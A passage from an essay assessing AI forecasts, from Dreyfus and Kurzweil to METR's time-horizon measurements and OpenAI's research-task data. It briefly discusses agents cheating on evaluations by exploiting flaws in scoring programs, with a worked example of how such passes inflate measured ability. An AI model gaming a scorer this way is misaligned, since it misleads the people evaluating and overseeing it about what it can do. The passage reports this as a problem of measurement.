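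Bar-Hillel was due to speak at the same conference the next day. He had planned to illustrate his fallacy with a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, which doesn't show that it will play the rest well. But Papert had just told the audience that Greenblatt's program played like a talented person with at least two years' experience, so Bar-Hillel admitted that he seemed to have been wrong. He later went to MIT to play the program himself. It played standard opening moves, each within a second or so. On the tenth move he deliberately played something no expert would recommend. The program calculated for about a minute and a half, then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

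### How Dreyfus's predictions turned out

In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh assess Dreyfus's 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They find the accuracy of his criticism all the more impressive because they consider him an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that decent chess computers were still a long way off. They also credit him with good reasons, such as the difficulty computers would have with ambiguous language.

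In their view, Dreyfus took his predictions too far. He thought computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that no direct work towards building intelligent machines was possible at the time. By the time of their assessment, digital computers could beat every human at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay. Stager and Martinez count pattern recognition as another of his failed predictions. Papert quotes Dreyfus as saying that chess and go needed an entirely different sort of computer, but digital computers now beat the best players at both.

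Dreyfus's admirers can reply that his real target was symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. Brey lists the assumptions Dreyfus rejected, including that people can express all knowledge in formal rules that hold regardless of context. Dreyfus did fairly well on this point, since the systems that now translate texts and recognize faces learned from examples rather than from rules that people wrote down. But these systems run on digital computers, and in the 1960s Dreyfus explicitly said that digital computers could not produce intelligent behaviour.

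A reader of the assessment questioned its praise for Dreyfus. He pointed out that if three-quarters of cases belong to one class, a program that always guesses that class will be right 75 percent of the time. Dreyfus always said that machines would fail, so his successes might show only that failure was common. One reply in the discussion was that Dreyfus had also got the reasons right. That is a fair defense of his predictions about translation, where the difficulty he named did hold researchers up. It helps less with his claim that the boundary was near, because the same reasons were supposed to support that claim too.

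These predictions failed, but an early success still doesn't guarantee that a project will reach its goal. That would be true even if every project since 1965 had reached its goal. The failed predictions do count heavily against the further claim that some particular goal is out of reach.

### What an early success is worth

A result can be evidence for a conclusion without proving it, and Bayes's rule can measure how strong that evidence is. Suppose someone initially thinks the present route to some goal, such as human-level AI, has a 20 percent chance of reaching it. They also think that a route that will reach the goal has a 90 percent chance of producing an early success. To apply the rule, they still need to know how often a route that will fail produces an early success.

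Imagine 100 research programmes like this one. Twenty are on a route that reaches the goal, and 18 of those have an early success. The other 80 are on dead ends. If 60 percent of dead ends begin well, that adds 48 programmes, so 18 of the 66 early successes lead to the goal, or about 27 percent. If only 10 percent of dead ends begin well, that adds 8, and the share is 18 in 26, or about 69 percent. In general, if *f* is the fraction of dead ends that begin well,

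chance of reaching the goal after an early success = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × *f*).

| Dead ends that begin well | Chance of reaching the goal after an early success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 96% |

In the first row, an early success does not change the probability of reaching the goal, because dead ends produce early successes as often as good routes do. In every other row, it raises the probability. Dreyfus held that limited early success is not a valid basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed. He was right if he meant that early success is not proof, but if he meant that it should not change anyone's estimate, he needed *f* to be about as high as in the first row.

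### How often failed programmes begin well

Nobody seems to have measured this fraction systematically, but Dreyfus's cases suggest that it is high. According to Stager and Martinez, his 1965 report found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition all began with dramatic success on simple problems, then ran into mounting difficulty with harder ones. Armstrong and colleagues write that the computer scientists of 1965 should have started checking whether this cycle of success, excitement, difficulties and stalling continued.

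But famous disappointments are a poor sample of failed projects. A project that never works attracts little money and few historians, so the failures people remember are mostly ones that began well. Suppose a historian lists ten failed programmes, all of which had an early success, while another forty failed at once and went unrecorded. The true fraction of failed programmes with an early success is then 10 in 50, or 20 percent, and an early success would raise the example's initial 20 percent chance of reaching the goal to about 53 percent. Anyone who relied on the historian's list would put the fraction at 100 percent and conclude that an early success was, if anything, a slightly bad sign.

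It is also hard to say which research programmes failed. In 1965 Dreyfus counted game playing among the fields in trouble, but chess programs later beat the world champion by the same general method, searching through possible moves, on much faster machines. Translation needed a different method. A list of failures made in 1965 would have included both fields, and today at least chess would have to be taken off it. Chess also shows that an early success can be a fair guide to whether a method will work without showing how long it will take, since Simon's forecast was wrong by thirty years.

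Some early successes are much more informative than others. A chess program that only looks up moves in a book of openings will play its first moves as well as a master, so good opening moves are almost no evidence that a program can play the whole game. Bar-Hillel's odd tenth move was a better test, because the book didn't cover it. Greenblatt's program failed that test, but a computer still beat the world champion thirty years later.

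## How did the singularity forecasts of the 2000s use scientific results?

Kurzweil based his singularity forecast on a growth curve covering a century of computing, and he argued that technology in general follows similar curves. Dreyfus treated the forecast as a first-step fallacy, but it had more support than a single early success.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. He adds that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises. A single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off near its limits. Kurzweil claims that a new method then takes over and growth continues.

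Kurzweil's main evidence is the speed of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, measured in calculations per second per $1,000. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and Moore's law covers only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

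In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he puts the argument into equations. V is computing speed per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

Knowledge then grows exponentially, and speed grows with it. Kurzweil next adds the resources that people devote to computing, which grow exponentially on their own account as c₃e^(c₄t). The equation becomes

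dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W,

and growth is now double exponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. This is still slower than the hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's model. Kurzweil considered hyperbolic equations too, but found the infinite knowledge they lead to hard to imagine, given finite matter and energy.

A list of machine speeds can't confirm that faster computers cause knowledge to grow in proportion. The equations also don't account for discoveries getting harder as knowledge accumulates, which Thorstad and other critics expect.

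The date of the hardware forecast has already passed. By Kurzweil's 2005 figures, a human brain can do 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and $1,000 would buy that much computing capacity around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, does about 83 trillion standard calculations per second. That is 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, or about 1/200 of the forecast. For the coarser arithmetic that AI programs can use, Nvidia's most favourable figure is about 16 times higher, which is still only about a twelfth of the forecast.

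Starting from the level that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2001, these figures imply that computing power per dollar doubled every 15 to 20 months. His formula has the doubling time falling from about 14 months to 11 over the same period. Growth was still exponential, but it didn't accelerate as he predicted. At the observed rates, his date for the $1,000 brain would be roughly five to twelve years too early.

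Kurzweil also forecast that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. He assumed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The total comes out if the first decade counts at twice the 2001 rate, the next at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

Unlike computing speed, technical progress as a whole has no unit, so this doubling isn't a measurement in the same sense. Kurzweil supports it with a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, that come closer together over time. But he chose the milestones himself, and people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

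Four past changes of method in computing do not show that a fifth must follow. Passenger transport also went from horses to trains, then to propeller planes and jets, and each change raised the top speed. But ordinary airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, and Concorde, which was twice as fast, stopped flying in 2003.

Kurzweil's best example is the Human Genome Project. Critics had warned that at the early pace it would take thousands of years. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he recalls that halfway through, researchers had collected only 1 percent of the genome. But the amount was doubling every year, and seven doublings take 1 percent past 100, so the critics' linear projection was badly wrong. The exponential extrapolation worked partly because the trend and the goal were both measured in letters of DNA, and finishing only required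 more letters. The number of letters collected doesn't measure progress on finding out what they do.

### Nordmann's objections

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, doubts that technology is accelerating at all. Born in 1956, he compares his life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. He had seen the rise of computing and the contraceptive pill, and a moon landing that led to little. Believers in acceleration point to a chart in which productivity rises steeply after 1750. Nordmann attributes that rise to capitalism, which creates markets and divides labour more finely, and he argues that economic growth isn't the same as technological progress.

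Nordmann's comparison has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because the result depends on which inventions are listed. A reader replied with dozens that had changed people's lives since about 1957, including pacemakers, brain scans, mobile phones and online shopping. Nordmann also wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States had fallen by more than half since the 1960s.

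The same reader objected that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and that the important question is whether anyone can build a self-improving AI. This objection works well as a defence of Good, who didn't mention any trend in his argument, but less well as a defence of Kurzweil, who gets his dates from the curve.

*What Singularity?*, a reply from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, concedes that a middle-class family in the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one does today. It attributes the lack of improvement to opposition to new technology, especially technology that is easy to make frightening, such as nuclear power. It argues that science kept advancing in the meantime, leaving "pent-up knowledge" that a culture friendlier to technology could turn into huge advances almost overnight.

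As the reply points out, computing faced little opposition and progressed quickly. But engineers could also keep shrinking its components, so the comparison doesn't show how much difference opposition made. Two of the scientific advances the reply lists for the period are also doubtful. Physicists had a workable quantum electrodynamics (the quantum theory of light and electrons) by about 1950, before Nordmann was born, and nobody has yet fully mapped the human brain. The reply also creates a difficulty for Kurzweil, because if public opposition can hold technologies back for half a century, then accelerating returns are not a law of technology, and forecasters have to predict politics too.

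Nordmann adds that even if technology had accelerated, extending the pattern to a singularity would be simple-minded. Moore's law held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent enormous sums to keep to it. They never denied that it would meet physical limits. He accuses believers in the singularity of extending it indefinitely, assuming that nanotechnology will overcome those limits, and then applying the same curve to biotechnology and the study of the mind.

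The first charge is unfair to Kurzweil, who predicted when Moore's law would end. The others fit him better. He called it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next and had high hopes for carbon nanotubes, but the graphics card of 2022 still used silicon transistors. He also wrote that nanotechnology is an information technology and "therefore" doubles in capability about every year, but putting a field in the same category as computing doesn't give it the same growth rate.

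Nordmann's example of the problem is the "lab on a chip", a small device that takes many measurements from one drop of blood. People had begun to worry that doctors would soon use such chips to routinely tell patients about future diseases that nobody could cure. He replies that the chip supplies only data, and that doctors already have more data than they can use. Predicting a disease also requires advances in pathology, physiology and other fields.

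More data can even make diagnosis harder. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood test so that it covers 95 percent of healthy people. A healthy patient who takes 20 tests can expect one abnormal result, and a chip that runs 1,000 tests would produce about 50. Running more tests wouldn't help doctors work out which of those results mattered.

Nordmann argues that few experts object to such claims because large projects now combine many disciplines. An electronics engineer and a physiologist would each be sceptical of an extravagant claim in their own field, but when they work together, each has to trust the other's statements. They also need funding and want to believe that their contributions will add up to something remarkable. This explanation is plausible, but Nordmann gives no specific case. It also covers only why a false claim might go unchallenged, so it doesn't help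 identify which claims are false.

### From 2 bits a minute to the speed of speech

Nordmann's most detailed example is the brain-computer interface, which lets paralysed people control a computer with signals from their brains. He writes that people could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. According to the argument, communication through such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020 if this rate of progress continued.

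Many curves pass through two points. A straight line adds 9.5 bits a minute each year and reaches 173 bits a minute in 2020, while an exponential multiplies the rate by 20 every four years and reaches about 1.4 million. English speakers in conversation say about 160 words a minute. At Nordmann's eight bits per letter, and counting six characters to a word including the space, that is about 7,700 bits a minute. The straight line therefore reaches fewer than four words a minute in 2020, while the exponential overtakes speech in 2013 and reaches nearly 30,000 words a minute by 2020.

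Neither curve matches the rate of speech in 2020. To reach that rate from 40 bits in 2006, it would have to double about every 22 months, which is within the 18 to 24 months Nordmann gives as the doubling time of Moore's law. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if someone had applied Moore's law to the 40-bit starting figure.

The starting figure, which greatly affects the exponential, is uncertain too. Nordmann cites no study for either number, so it isn't clear that the two describe the same kind of device. A 2002 review by Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues put the maximum rate at 10 to 25 bits a minute.

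| Rate in 2002 (bits a minute) | Rate in 2006 | Straight line to 2020 | Exponential to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 173 | 1,430,000 |
| 10 | 40 | 145 | 5,120 |
| 25 | 40 | 93 | 207 |

The later results came from people with electrodes implanted in their brains. In 2021 Frank Willett and colleagues at Stanford described a paralysed man who imagined writing letters by hand. Their software recognized 90 characters a minute, about 94 percent of them correctly. That is 720 bits a minute on Nordmann's scale, four times the straight-line forecast for 2020 but about a tenth of the speed of speech.

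In 2023 Willett's group reported 62 words a minute from a woman who had lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. As she tried to speak, the software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got about 24 percent of the words wrong, or 9 percent with a vocabulary of 50. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5 percent accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary for a man with ALS, who conversed at about 32 words a minute. Each result came from a single participant.

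The forecasters were right that progress would be far faster than a straight line through the early figures. They were wrong about the date, and a system that works for one person after brain surgery is still far from one that most people would use instead of talking. The rate also can't keep doubling indefinitely because, as Nordmann noted in jest, the computer would eventually have to transmit our thoughts before we had them.

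Nordmann thought the forecast ignored the great concentration it takes to send each bit. He argued that to remove this obstacle, researchers would have to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes. The Stanford team got around part of this problem by asking people to attempt familiar movements, such as writing or speaking, and training software to recognize the signals that went with them. The software decodes attempted movements, so Nordmann was right that this isn't mind reading. But he underestimated how much could be done without reading thoughts.

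### Moving atoms

Kurzweil's forecasts also rely on machines the size of molecules. Richard Jones, a physicist who studies matter at that scale, criticizes this idea in *Against Transhumanism*, a short e-book of his essays. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body.

In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, Jones (2008) describes how an IBM scientist used a tiny needle to position individual xenon atoms on a nickel surface at a very low temperature. The engineer Eric Drexler had made a much more ambitious proposal for rigid molecular machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide effective tools against poverty, pollution and disease.

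Moving xenon atoms with a needle, as IBM did, is several steps short of running a molecular factory. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, and the cold kept the atoms in place. A builder of machines needs atoms that bond firmly into working parts, and a medical machine must work in the warm, wet conditions of the body, where water molecules constantly knock it about. Building this way would also be slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a million machines that each placed a million atoms a second would need about 1,600 years to assemble it. Drexler's plan therefore relies heavily on machines that copy themselves, and the IBM experiment did not show that anyone could build one.

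In a passage quoted in Prisco's *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones* (2016), Jones accepts that molecular machines are possible in principle, since living cells are full of them. But their evolved designs make use of the physics at that scale, while Drexler's rigid parts have to work against it, so Jones expects advanced nanotechnology to arrive by a different path. A participant in *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a forum discussion, accuses him of attacking a straw man, because supporters had long known that Drexler's first designs were a bit naive. That may be so, but better designs on paper still don't demonstrate that the machines would work. By 2026 molecular technology had made a good deal of progress, mostly through chemistry rather than rigid machines that place one atom at a time.

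### Copying a brain

Kurzweil expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning living brains from the inside by 2030. Some transhumanists hope that a detailed enough scan would allow mind uploading, or running a person's mind on a computer. In Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded*, Jones sets a practical standard by which uploading succeeds if nobody could distinguish the simulation's output from the original brain's.

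When Jones wrote, scientists had a complete wiring diagram for only one animal, the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 nerve cells. A human brain has about 100 billion. Its thinnest fibres are a few hundred millionths of a millimetre across, and to trace them researchers must slice the tissue very thinly and image it with an electron microscope. Magnetic resonance imaging can scan a whole living brain, but it only resolves details down to about a millimetre. Jones thought researchers would probably map a dead human brain within decades, but not a living one.

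Jones points out that even with a perfect map of the brain, a simulation would also need the electrical state of the cells and the strength of each connection, which changes as the brain processes information. He contrasts the brain with the processor in a phone. Engineers can predict what each processor will do, even though no two are identical atom for atom, because they designed the circuits so that small physical differences don't affect the digital result. Nobody designed the brain that way, and in Jones's view its basic unit of information processing is the molecule, so a true simulation would have to track molecules, which no foreseeable computer could do.

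Later work on flies supports part of this argument and weakens another. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 nerve cells. They made it from slices of a dead brain, as Jones would have expected. But Philip Shiu and colleagues then built a simple model from the wiring and the types of chemical signal, without simulating individual molecules, and it correctly predicted which cells respond to certain tastes. So simulating at least some behaviour doesn't require molecular detail. Reproducing one particular fly, with whatever it has learned, would be a much stricter test.

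Jones is confident that nobody now alive will be uploaded. He also suggests, very tentatively, that quantum randomness might make uploading impossible in principle. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist, agrees about the timing and finds Jones's predictions more plausible than Kurzweil's. He rejects the quantum argument for much the same reason as Chalmers, that the brain is a physical system which engineers could reproduce, if necessary in a material other than silicon, once they understood its important properties. This is a reasonable reply to the suggestion that uploading might be impossible, but it leaves open which properties are important.

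Jones complains that transhumanists treat technology as if it developed by itself. Prisco replies that he and like-minded transhumanists make plans, not predictions, and use "will" to express what they intend to do. That answers the charge of fatalism for people who do speak this way, but not for Kurzweil, who attached dates to his forecasts and said that one could "confidently predict" the continued growth of computing.

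The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("ems" are emulated brains), published on Overcoming Bias. He writes that brain scientists do see familiar design principles at work in brains, and he would rather rely on the experts in each field than on a physicist's general scepticism. But if Nordmann is right about collaborations, each expert may be reliable on one part of the plan while nobody has checked whether the parts fit together.

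### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an essay disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) lays out their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain in detail, copying one, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Copying a brain, they argued, would still require understanding how its parts behave. They thought AI research was far from creating an equivalent and wasn't improving exponentially.

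They expected understanding to come too slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. According to the passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) contrasts their claim that the brain is getting harder to understand "as we learn more" with Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress. Kurzweil's equations leave out this brake, and the outcome depends on whether it is stronger than the feedback he included.

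Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. But that essay had already conceded Allen's first point by calling hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without understanding it. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he proposed learning how each type of nerve cell works and how the brain's functional modules connect, then using that knowledge to guide the design of intelligent systems.

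He also argued against the brake, saying that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks because the genome that specifies its design compresses to about 50 million bytes. The genome's size does limit how much separate design information evolution could have put in the brain. But short instructions can produce results that are very hard to work out, and an adult brain also contains a lifetime of learning, so a small genome doesn't show that neuroscientists will finish by any particular date.

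AI Impacts concluded that Allen's case had too little support to settle the matter. Allen said that progress was slow and that there was far to go, but without comparable measures of both, nobody can work out whether getting there will take thirty years or three hundred. Kurzweil's case has the same problem, because he measured hardware.

The language models of the 2020s were built mainly from scratch, an option that Allen and Greaves had thought remote. They are large artificial neural networks, and engineers trained them without a detailed theory of the human brain. Kurzweil had called copying the brain's design the "most compelling" route, but he also listed training neural networks as one alternative. He predicted that computers would read and understand documents by the second decade of the century. The complexity brake may still slow neuroscience, but it slowed AI much less than Allen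 and Greaves expected.

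## What do today's measurements of AI ability show, and under what conditions?

Kurzweil's curve measured hardware and did not show how quickly the abilities of AI systems were growing. The best-known attempt to measure that growth comes from METR, the nonprofit behind the estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's central measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors closely study METR's chart of time horizons for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

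### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, because √(2 × 8) = 4.

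In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, which is to write code that processes payments and catches duplicates from different time zones in different currencies. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent, which is a language model with tools and a program that lets it work through many steps. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers check whether it cheated on any attempt and change the scores where necessary.

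Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. One can write it as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. To find the 80 percent horizon, one looks for the length at which the chance is 0.8. If b is 1, that length is a quarter of h, so an agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours would succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

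The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people. A 50 percent success rate can include tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. When METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

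### The trend and its uncertainties

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. The doubling time on the chart before the update was about four months, according to the same account.

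Measurement had been getting harder for some time, as the earlier values show. The first four rows come from METR's January 2026 revision, and the last is a later estimate reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
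| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The interval is widest for Opus 4.6 because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called the suite "nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that would take a person eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

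The measured growth rate depends on the start date and the tasks used. In the January revision, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR's previous task suite gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, which made the measured growth between them steeper.

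A tenfold increase in human time also isn't always the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models passed through this easier range during 2024, so a growth rate that starts in 2024 probably includes some doublings that required little gain in ability.

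But growth stayed fast after that. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from one hour to 12 hours in just under a year, doubling about every 97 days. Given the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6's horizon alone, the doubling time could be anywhere from 57 to 149 days.

Evaluators must also choose how to score cheating. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, but 20 of those passes came from exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. If the curve has b = 1, counting those 20 as successes gives a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, while counting them as failures gives 5.3 hours. METR's reviewers look for such cases by hand and with software, but they must still decide which tricks count as cheating.

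METR also had to choose the kind of curve to extend. Using models released up to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An exponential implies steady doubling, which, as the philosophical models showed, is not an intelligence explosion. The shorter doubling times since 2024 suggest acceleration, but *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that it will be temporary. The post argues that AI companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that they can't keep doing so once the share is already large.

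METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowing. But it notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the data can't show where a ceiling might be.

### From a working day or two to a working month

Forecasters often ask when AI systems will be able to do a month's work (about 167 hours). Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported a projection from METR's first study that this would happen by 2030. Going from one hour in early 2025 to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which at seven months each would finish in mid-2029.

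The same calculation now gives a wide range of answers, depending on the starting horizon. Reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167 / current horizon) doublings, which is 3.4 doublings from a 16-hour horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80 percent horizon for Mythos Preview at about four hours, which would require 5.4 doublings.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 131 days | At 196 days |
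|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours (50 percent, top of the Opus 4.6 interval) | 1.3 | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 16 hours (50 percent, Mythos Preview) | 3.4 | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 5 hours (50 percent, bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval) | 5.1 | 15 months | 22 months | 33 months |
| 4 hours (80 percent, Mythos Preview) | 5.4 | 16 months | 23 months | 35 months |

Counting from spring 2026, the projected dates for a month-long task in the two Mythos Preview rows range from early 2027 to early 2029. The middle column is closest to the recent doubling time of about four months. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, so the dates in that row could be earlier.

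All of these dates assume that the trend continues. Megan Kinniment, who co-wrote the first study and the November update, told IEEE Spectrum that this would require enough training data and further improvements in hardware and software. She added that businesses would need higher reliability than 50 percent. On a curve with b = 1, a horizon of 16 hours at 50 percent falls to four hours at 80 percent and about ten minutes at 99 percent. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, but it expects the trend to be similar.

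The people METR times come to each task without any background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a month on METR's scale is not a month of an experienced employee's work. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, in which case a 167-hour task might take that person two working days. An agent also can't reach a month on this scale by doing many small jobs, because METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

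### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks are well-specified, meaning each has a clear goal and an easy, reliable check of success. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of how these tasks differ from real work: software scores the results, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR's first study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

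In the November update, METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Around the same time, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. Both organizations tested models on their own kind of work, so the results may not represent other workplaces, but they cover some of the judgment that METR's older tasks left out.

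OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a much larger body of real work. It reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026, and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those involving writing code for running finished models.

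Fitting the same kind of curve to these rates allows a comparison with METR's. If each range counts as a task of its middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled every five months, only slightly slower than on METR's chart, though the horizon itself is far shorter. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. At that pace it would take a year and a half to double.

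This is a rough calculation from two points, and the 80 percent values require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either range. Naam uses more of OpenAI's data and, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, also gets an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. He gets about nine minutes from similar Google data. He finds that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

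Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. That would take 27 months at 89 days per doubling, or five years at 196 days. At a year and a half per doubling, as in the rough calculation, it would take about 14 years, though that rate is too uncertain to support such a long forecast.

Naam calculates that horizons predicted from the capability index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long newcomers take, while the companies estimate how long their own staff would take. If staff were ten times faster than newcomers, a gap of three or four times would remain, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

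The companies' figures also have weaknesses. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn what agents are good at and hand over more of that, which would exaggerate it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that changes in what its researchers delegate may explain part of the gain. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people must correct.

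The ability that METR measures carries over to real research work, but not fully. Naam is right that METR's horizons don't show how long a job an agent can take over at a company. But his title goes too far, because the charts can be accurate about the tasks they cover, and success rates on OpenAI's longer tasks have roughly doubled or more in seven months.

### Mathematics

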